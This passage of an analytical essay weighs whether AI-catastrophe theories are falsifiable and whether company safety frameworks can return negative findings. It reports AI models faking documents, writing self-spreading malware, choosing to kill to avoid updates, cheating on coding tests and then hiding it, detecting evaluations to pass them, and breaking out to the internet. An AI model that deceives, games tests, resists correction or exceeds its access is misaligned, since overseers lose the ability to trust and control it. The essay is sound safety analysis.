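| An early Claude Opus 4 faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware | People scheme to protect themselves | Scheming helps with almost any goal | Whether any person would want what it was protecting |
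| In a hypothetical scenario, nine of ten models showed a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update | People have killed to survive | Survival helps with almost any goal | The same |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked its way through coding tests | People cheat | The model aims at passing tests, not at working code | Whether it cheats when cheating gains nothing a person would value |
| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Many people have been antisemites | Unusual conditions expose strange drives | Whether its views resemble any human extremist's |
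| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | People flatter | The model aims at approval, not at the user's good | Whether it flatters in ways no person would enjoy |
| Chatbots fed users' delusions | Cult leaders do this | The model aims at some odd feature of the conversation | Whether it pursues that feature when the user gets nothing from it |

The theories propose different motives in each row but mostly predict the same behaviour. If someone judged each case 20% more probable under alien drives, and the cases were independent, the six together would favour that theory by 1.2⁶, or about 3 to 1. Even that ratio is too high, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose the cases for being alarming. With so many conversations and tests to search, they would almost certainly have found six alarming cases under either theory.

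It may be possible to explain the cheating without either theory. A commenter on a repost of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. The program had no human text to imitate, and it did what the researchers had rewarded. The commenter adds that this happened before MIRI existed, so MIRI deserves no special credit for foreseeing such failures.

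Much of the disagreement is about what "alien" means. Yudkowsky and Soares use it both for drives towards ends nobody intended and for a psychology strikingly unlike a human one. All six cases are alien in the first sense, because no company wanted them. Few are alien in the second sense, which is the one Barnett and colleagues attack. Their own term, "human", covers people as different as Hitler and a flatterer, so someone who argues that chatbots have human drives could find a precedent for almost anything a chatbot does.

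The appendix contains better evidence for an inhuman psychology than the six cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them, and GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other language models judged delightful. Barnett and colleagues discuss neither example. They do discuss jailbreaks, the strange inputs that make a model ignore its rules, but see no reason to expect future AIs to work among inputs chosen to break them. Some of the appendix's other examples are plainly imitation, such as a chatbot that recalled a vacation with its ex-wife. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also doubts the alien premise. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he argues that training on so much human writing plausibly gives models many human-like concepts. But a model could understand honesty much as people do and still not care about it.

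The six cases are more useful as evidence against a different rival view, that it is easy to make AIs reliably nice. If that were true, few people would have expected nine models out of ten to show a willingness to kill. So Yudkowsky and Soares can be right that the cases count against this view, while Barnett and colleagues are right that the same cases do little to establish alien drives.

Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. One commenter answered that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, so it hardly matters whether an AI's drives are alien. Another replied that this is a different argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's and needs its own defence. In Lakatos's terms, the new argument has a different core, so evidence that AIs would have alien drives does not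 support it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that ultimately aims to automate all valuable work, which is close to what the book says nobody should attempt. In the comments on the repost, Barnett acknowledged that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does from his, but said he had formed them before he planned to start a company. Another commenter pointed out that MIRI pays Yudkowsky and Soares and that its funding depends on people fearing AI. These interests give readers good reason to check which cases each side selected, but they don't show which side is right.

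### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They also argue that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. These are different objections, because a lack of plots can count against the theory only if the theory is falsifiable.

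The two charges are consistent only if Yudkowsky and Soares made predictions that failed and then reinterpreted them, as Popper said the later Marxists had done. Barnett and colleagues suggest that either this happened or the claims were always too vague to fail. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily companies would make them behave in a friendly way. But failing to foresee something is not predicting the opposite, and the essay does not quote an earlier prediction that failed.

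Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Companies repeatedly trained them to sound friendly, so a model's claim to be friendly is very weak evidence that it is. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make us suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, since poisoners also share food. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody trained the coworker to look generous. But they are right that the possibility of a hidden motive is not evidence that one exists.

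It can be reasonable to give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour. Suppose that in some stress test a model with alien drives would misbehave 10% of the time and a nice one 1%. One misbehaviour favours alien drives by 10 to 1, while one good result favours niceness by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90). But 50 independent good results in a row favour niceness by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1. Anyone who counts the failures must therefore also count the tests that models passed, which the list of six mostly omits.

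A defender can answer that a model may pass because it detects the test. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites 2025 research finding that models sometimes detect tests and behave innocently to pass them. If an alien model would pass as often as a nice one, 50 passes are no evidence that a model is nice. This objection is fair, but it needs evidence about how often models detect the particular test.

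On another page of the appendix, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares address a result that favours their opponents. Emergent misalignment suggests that bad traits occur together in a model, so good ones might too, and a company could perhaps instil many of them by training one. They call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one", and conclude that weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. They doubt that it matters for superintelligence, because the model's idea of goodness may differ from actual goodness and may not drive its behaviour.

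To their credit, Yudkowsky and Soares admit some surprise. Both reservations are reasonable, but they would apply to almost any good behaviour in a current model. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say there what result would have led them to make a major update.

### The defenders' replies

The defenders' best reply is that the theory concerns systems that do not exist yet. An AI too weak to overpower people has little to gain by trying, whatever its motives, so the theory implies that it will behave well now. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between when an AI could not kill everyone and when it could. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that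 way.

No one can demand a catastrophe as a repeatable experiment, since people might not survive the first one. Defenders argue that until one happens, we have to judge the reasoning itself by checking its assumptions and building models, much as an engineer can reject a bridge design without waiting for the bridge to fall. They are right, but the engineer's calculations rely on theories of materials that many earlier bridges have tested. Yudkowsky and Soares need similarly tested theories to support their inference from present training methods to the motives of a superintelligence.

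Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who plays chess against the best program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. Critics reply that confidence in such an endpoint comes from a theory or a record that people have already tested, and that predicting the endpoint usually implies something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, and the chess player can predict that their position will get worse.

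Defenders say they did predict the path. They expected AI to become powerful, general and capable of acting on its own when many people doubted that it would. They were right and those doubters were wrong, but some optimists expected the same thing, so this success gives no reason to prefer the prediction of catastrophe to the optimists' prediction.

### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

Some defenders reply that the charge of unfalsifiability applies equally to the optimists' view. If optimists and pessimists expect the same things for the next ten years, nothing that happens in those years can favour either view over the other. This symmetry certainly holds for likelihood ratios, because if a result has a likelihood ratio of r for one theory against another, the ratio for the second against the first is 1/r.

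Critics who reject the symmetry are using a different definition, Popper's falsifiability, which applies to one theory at a time. For example, no amount of waiting can contradict the claim that Jesus will come again, but the claim that he will never return would be false if he arrived tomorrow. Defenders reply that anyone who gives the return some probability each year should become slightly less confident with every year that passes without it.

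Each side is right under its own definition of "testable", and a forecast with a date illustrates why the difference matters. Suppose a pessimist gives a 95% chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2045, and an optimist gives 5%. If people are still alive in 2045, the evidence favours the optimist by 19 to 1. If they are not, it favours the pessimist by 19 to 1, but nobody is left to work that out.

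The book's title is a conditional claim. If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2045, people's survival until then is almost no evidence of what one would do. If somebody has built one and people go on living alongside it, the claim is false. The claim therefore meets Popper's criterion, provided its supporters say beforehand what counts as superintelligence and how long people would have to survive. Otherwise they could always say that the AI was not yet capable enough or was waiting to act.

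### Theories that allow anything before the disaster

A better complaint than unfalsifiability is that some pessimists' views seem compatible with anything that happens before the disaster. If an optimist correctly predicts the behaviour of current models in detail, such a pessimist's view becomes less credible relative to the optimist's, just as the flexible framework did relative to its rival in the five-case example.

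Critics argue that older worries about the difficulty of specifying human goals implied that it would be hard to get a model like GPT-4 to do what people meant. Training it on human feedback worked reasonably well, which would have been less surprising to someone who expected models to pick up most of their values from their training data. One defender answered that he would have expected the same behaviour if given a description of GPT-4's training. He expects this kind of training to fail in systems that act much more independently and understand their own situation well.

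A pessimist can accept the optimist's whole account of current models and add that it stops holding at some higher level of ability. The two then agree about every result so far, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1. These results don't weaken the pessimist's case, but the pessimist can't count the shared account's successes as evidence for catastrophe. If the optimist's account gives no reason to expect a change at that higher level, the pessimist has to provide one.

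### What would count against "iteration will fix it"

Barnett and colleagues expect companies to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing versions, observing problems and correcting them. They say that language models became dramatically more controllable in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also reject the sharp gap between before and after. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can still notice and correct problems.

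This view can be as flexible as the one its supporters criticise. They can say that iteration has worked if a company corrects a fault, and that the company needs another round if the fault comes back. Unless someone limits the number of rounds, no fault can count against the view.

Jailbreaks already provide some evidence that iteration can fail. According to the appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies have not managed to prevent them despite all their efforts, and the best jailbreakers often break a new model within hours. An optimist could reply that jailbreaks have become harder, or that they do little damage. Either may be true, but the optimist should say how common or harmful jailbreaks would have to be to count as a failure of iteration.

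A correction can also hide a fault without removing it. One user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet apologised when caught cheating and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satire on the plan of solving problems as they arise, makes the same point. A scholar beats Nicholas with a club for revealing how he thinks, then announces that the problem is gone because he has trained Nicholas not to want that. Fewer reported faults could therefore mean that a company has repaired the model or that it has taught the model to hide them. To tell which, an optimist needs a measure that the company did not use in training.

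Only a fault that nobody survives to correct would settle the dispute, so neither optimists nor pessimists can run the decisive test. Repairs made while AI is still too weak to resist them are also consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Optimists could instead commit to a claim that can be checked earlier, for example that a weaker model will always reveal a dangerous tendency before a stronger one does serious harm with it. A single serious harm without such a warning would then count against their view. Under this rule, they would also have had to decide whether the 2026 break-ins by Claude models, which Anthropic discovered only afterwards, were a failure of iteration or a timely warning.

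### Looking for a difference that people can measure

Bets are one way to make people commit to predictions. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano looked for a bet on which their predictions differed, and settled on how soon AI would solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The bet tests their expectations about the speed of AI progress, but does little to test claims about AI's motives.

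A pessimist who wins a bet on catastrophe can't collect. In the comments on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, two people discussed a way around this. The optimist would pay the pessimist $1,000 immediately. If money still mattered at the end of 2034, the pessimist would pay back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global stocks. They had not agreed on final terms. Such a bet would make both of them state their confidence, but it would provide no evidence about AI before 2034.

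In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure in current models the difference between an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal and a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal. One of the team, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he thought that harms resembling industrial accidents were more likely than a takeover by a single misaligned AI. His theory came before these experiments and could have failed them.

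The team usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10, and the model answers 11 half the time and 15 the other half. Its average answer is 13, so the squared bias is 9. The variance is 4, and the total error is the sum of the two, 13. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence, which here is 4/13, or 31%. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

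They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Where models reasoned longer or took more actions, more of their error came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but about as accurate.

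Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' errors on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

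Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently instead of pursuing a stable wrong goal. RobertM, a LessWrong user, objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that their measure of coherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever misses its target. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. He adds that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

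One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle whether the paper's conclusion is true. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

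The main weakness of Hägele and colleagues' evidence in the dispute about alien drives is their choice of tasks. An AI with a hidden goal has no reason to give the same wrong answer to a science question every time, so its errors on such questions could also be mostly variance. The researchers also chose tasks on which they believed companies had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where companies reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

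The safety questions bear more directly on the dispute. When the team asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. A strong and stable drive to survive should have produced more consistent answers, so this is slight evidence against such a drive in that model. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe language models as switching easily between personas, and they could use this to explain the varied answers. They could also have cited consistent answers as a sign of an alien drive. The experiment would test their theory only if they said beforehand how consistent the answers should be.

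## Whether a company's safety assessment could come out negative

A company that has trained a new model must decide whether to release it before optimists and pessimists have settled their dispute. Many leading developers have published rules for such decisions, known as frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" models are the most capable of the day). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what legally counts as a violation remains unclear. Such a law also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

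### Where a framework can absorb a bad finding

A typical framework lists categories of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each category, it sets capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it passes them. It also explains how the company decides whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues say these parts should ideally form an if-then rule. If a measurable indicator of risk reaches one threshold, a measurable indicator of safeguards has to reach another, and if it can't, the company pauses development or deployment.

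A bad finding can lose its force at any of these points:

| Part | Bad finding | How a company can absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | A model does harm of a kind nobody listed | Treat the harm as outside the framework |
| Capability threshold | A model does well on a test of dangerous abilities | Decide that the threshold meant something worse, or that the test was faulty |
| Required safeguards | A promised safeguard fails or isn't ready | Accept another one as equivalent |
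| Release decision | A model misses a requirement | Use discretion, or revise the requirement |

Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied left room for a company to avoid a negative result. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them, and wrote that they "may consider" pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if every company's models became more dangerous at the same rate, none of them would register an increase.

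Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because nobody can specify every safeguard for a system that doesn't exist yet, and a substitute may be better than the original. But the requirement no longer restricts the people who want to release the model if they also decide, after the original safeguard has failed, what counts as an equivalent safeguard.

Reinterpreting a test is harder to spot, because the threshold stays where it was. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its models were used internally. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, found that the company's summary had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse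 to provide much evidence about overall risk. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. That may be good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it did not exist when the company decided to release the model.

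Companies can also blame the set-up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic told Congress the Claude break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. Blaming the set-up is sometimes right, as it probably was with the Sobral telescope, but in that case people doubted the telescope before the analysis.

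### A safety case, claim by claim

A framework sets out what a company should do about a risk, and a safety case is meant to show that the risk is acceptable. A safety case consists of a main claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. For frontier AI, Stelling and colleagues distinguish three usual kinds of argument: that the model can't do serious harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), and that it is unlikely to try (alignment).

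Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all of its behaviour without the company knowing. The eight also include claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

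The claim about unknown misalignment has four supports: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how the company trained these particular models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Anthropic considers the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each support, and "very unlikely" on all four together. Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially puts the probability of hidden misalignment at 30% and that each support divides the odds by three. Four independent supports would reduce the probability to about 0.5%. If all four would fail together, for instance because a model that hides its motives well would defeat every one of them, they count as a single support and the probability falls only to 12.5%.

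This problem especially affects evidence from experience with earlier models. If an earlier model had successfully hidden its misalignment, the company's records would show an aligned model.

Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. This is more candid than leaving readers to find the gaps, but a stated limitation doesn't make an assessment easier to fail unless someone also says how much test recognition would change the rating.

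A company's safety ratings can at least get worse. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for a category of chemical and biological risk, though neither rating rose above "low". The second increase came after the company found an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Earlier assessments had overstated the company's protection because the gap had gone unnoticed.

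### A promise to pause, and what became of it

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows what happens when a company revises the last part of the if-then rule. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The wording left room to argue about whether the procedures were adequate, but it was clear about what the company had to do if they weren't. If Anthropic had admitted falling short and kept scaling, it would have broken its commitment.

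Calvin complains that the third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. In Mowshowitz's summary of his long reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also said that much of what Calvin criticised follows from Anthropic's long-standing strategy of staying at the frontier, where its example does most to raise standards across the industry.

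That reason is coherent, because the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and careless ones carry on. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, so the reason doesn't show that the company learned anything about whether pausing works. Calvin's complaint also doesn't show that the company changed the rule to excuse a particular model. Under the revision, Anthropic's assessors can still conclude that a model is too risky, but that conclusion no longer commits the company to stopping on its own.

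Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes. Anthropic does better here, since its August report has a section on changes to the policy, which covers revised thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers who have both versions of a threshold can apply the old one to the new models. This is worth doing for AI research because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

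### Why METR's agreement is not much comfort

METR had reviewed the report's section on misalignment the month before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly lightweight review based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

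Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

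The doubt about detection matters more than the agreement, because it determines how much evidence the company's own verdict provides. Suppose the company's methods produce a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If they also produce that verdict 80% of the time when the risk is high, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and a reader who started at even odds should end up only 54% confident that the risk is low. If they produce it just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the ratio is 9.5 and the reader should be about 90% confident. The company would publish the same verdict in both cases. An assessment with the 80% miss rate comes close to what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

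The reviewers' reason for agreeing is also temporary. An inability argument covers only the models that someone has tested, and companies are trying to make the next ones more capable. Once models can do serious harm, the conclusion will have to rest on alignment and control, the parts of the case that didn't persuade METR. The inability argument is also getting harder to check. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

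Outside scrutiny led Anthropic to find an incident that its own search had missed. Before it disclosed the first three break-ins in July, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had access, so the count of three covered only the transcripts Anthropic had searched. The company came across the missing set in August while collecting material to send to METR, and found that it contained a fourth incident, from January.

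### When OpenAI's checks came out badly

Some assessments have had results the company can't have wanted. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. When the model came out in September, it was the first that OpenAI had rated Critical for cyber risk. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the rating means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

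OpenAI defined the Critical level long before it had a model to apply it to. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework describes a Critical model as one that can, among other things, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. "Many" and "hardened" leave some room for argument, but the definition is concrete enough for someone else to design a test for it.

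UK AISI ran a test that could have come out negative. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published in December 2026, it reported having models attack a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way in. Both Astra models compromised it unaided in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. The institute concluded that the result supports the Critical rating for both models.

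The test conditions favoured the attacking models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave them extra access at the start, so they might do worse against a defended company. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, so not every strong model passes the test. If Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain the difference in results.

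OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" also helped, because it puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, so an inconclusive result leads to more precautions. If OpenAI had required proof that Astra was Critical before acting, it could have carried on as before after the same inconclusive result.

Despite the rating, most customers were due to get the model within days, with its most powerful hacking abilities reserved for a small group of trusted testers. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical finding meant halting further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards adequate to that level, so OpenAI could decide what was adequate after seeing the result. OpenAI says it paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its models' attack on Hugging Face, held back some larger training runs for longer while it set higher safety and security standards for them, and restarted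 the large run on 28 August under the new requirements. The new standards may be good, but OpenAI wrote them when it already had a model waiting.

A Critical rating also has some appeal for a company, since it advertises how powerful the model is. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a safety check can block a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Unlike power, those traits don't help sell a model. The delay also came at an awkward time, because investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to offer shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety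 standoff* (2026) had noted the month before.

For the tests to have this effect, OpenAI needed a standard that the model could fail and someone with the authority to act on a failure. It had recently strengthened that authority. Its listed safeguards for Astra and similar models include an alignment evaluation that blocks internal use until a model passes. If staff do nothing after a bad result, the model stays blocked, whereas under an advisory evaluation the release goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

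OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The release is reassuring only if OpenAI had corrected the underlying fault, rather than just taught the model to pass the tests. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the same worry about companies' alignment benchmarks in general.

### What a high score would show

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 54%.

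| Area | Median score | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The median framework scores 18%, but one that combined the commitments companies have already made would score 54%. A company can't easily dismiss those commitments as impractical when others have made them. The combined framework would score lowest on analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and what measurement would show that a model exceeds it. These commitments matter most for whether an assessment could come out negative.

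A high score would not show that a framework would catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues measured whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they warn that documents may not reflect what companies do. A framework could earn full marks for naming a precise threshold even if the test for that threshold missed most dangerous models.

Adding up scores also hides weak steps. To catch a dangerous model, a company has to look for the right risk, have a test that detects it, read the result honestly, and act on it. Suppose the test works 10% of the time and the other three steps each work 95% of the time. The average is 74%, but the company would catch fewer than one dangerous model in eleven.

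There is no record of which frameworks have caught dangerous models and which have missed them, so nobody can test whether scores predict detection. The few known cases don't suggest a close relationship. METR doubted the detection methods of the company with the highest score, while OpenAI, which scored no higher, shelved a model. Both companies have changed their practices since 2025, so this comparison is very rough. Specific commitments are still useful because they let outsiders see when a company breaks one.

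### Claims that someone else can check

Even a specific claim is hard to challenge if the company keeps the evidence to itself. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest for other people to reproduce. Researchers who report a result in image recognition usually release the code, the model and a fixed set of test images. But when a company reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons above the company's threshold, it almost never publishes the testing protocol or the reason for the threshold.

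They propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require a claim inventory from anyone whose paper makes a safety claim about a frontier model. The inventory would list each claim, its scope, its main uncertainties and the materials needed to check it. How strongly the paper could state the claim would then depend on who had access to those materials:

| Tier | Who can check the claim | What the claim can support |
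|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, by rerunning the evaluation | Full ordinary empirical support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | No outsider | Context only, not a conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

The restricted tier is the most useful idea here. Companies have good reasons to keep some material secret, such as a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. The proposal would allow this, but companies couldn't base a claim that the model is safe enough on the hidden test. Reviewers could also challenge the tier a paper's authors chose.

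The proposal covers papers submitted to a conference, but companies publish most of their risk reports on their own websites. It also assumes there is a definite claim to check. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, so auditing them is premature. She would rather see companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence, and publish enough of it for readers to judge both the company and the investigators. I find this persuasive for broad verdicts such as "the risk is low", but it applies less well to the Critical cyber rating, which was definite enough for UK AISI to test.

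Repeating a test also does not show that it can detect danger. An auditor who repeated GS Yuasa's battery scans would have missed the same defects, but scanning a battery with a known defect would have revealed that the scans could not detect it.

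## How to design a test that a framework could fail

A known defect tests a scanner because a useless scanner would miss it. Deborah Mayo, the philosopher who thinks astronomers had good evidence of a fault in the Sobral telescope, asks something similar of every test. On her account, a claim has passed a severe test if it fits the result and would very probably have fitted worse had it been false:

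severity = P(a worse fit than the one observed, if the claim is false)

The definition does not depend on whether anyone used the result to build the claim. Two of Mayo's examples, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show why. In one, a teacher calculates her class's average score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by adding up the scores and dividing by the number of students. She gets, say, 1121. Her hypothesis that the average is 1121 came entirely from the data and was certain to fit them. But if the average had been anything else, the same calculation would almost certainly have given a different number, so the hypothesis has passed about as severe a test as possible.

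The other example, Kish's study of infant experiences and later traits, did not severely test the claim that infancy affects personality, because it searched so widely that it would probably have found high correlations even if the claim were false. In 1952, the sociologist William Sewell made 460 comparisons of this kind. Eighteen were significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong at most one time in twenty. If there were no real effects, he should have expected about 23 significant results.

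Someone who reinterprets the word "protect" after every incident can always find a reading that fits what the model did. Counting how often a model resists a particular order is a better test. The count also comes from the data, but a model that behaved differently would have produced a different count.

### Writing the test down beforehand

Before anyone knows the result, researchers preregister a test by recording what they expect and how they will interpret each outcome. If the framework is stated in words, they should first record what each of its terms refers to in the test case.

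Suppose supporters of an invented claim, that AI systems under pressure protect their goals, want to test it. They plan 50 separate runs in which they will order a model to abandon its task. They write down that the model protects its goal if it keeps working after the order or interferes with the means of stopping it. Complying does not count, whatever reasons the model gives. They also list the faults that make a run invalid, such as a broken tool or a garbled order, and have someone who hasn't seen what the model did check for them.

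The plan should also set the number of attempts, because a tester who can choose it afterwards can call the same model robust or broken. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models and making them safe, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that the success of jailbreaks depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who gets 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

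Next, the supporters give a probability to every possible outcome, including a category for anything they did not think of. They also ask someone who holds a rival view to do the same. Here the rival thinks models resist shutdown only when their instructions are unclear, and the order in this test is clear:

| What the model does | Goal protection | Unclear instructions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
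| Refuses and carries on | 55% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Pretends to comply | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| Stalls | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Complies | 5% | 60% | 1/12 |
| Anything else | 5% | 5% | 1 |

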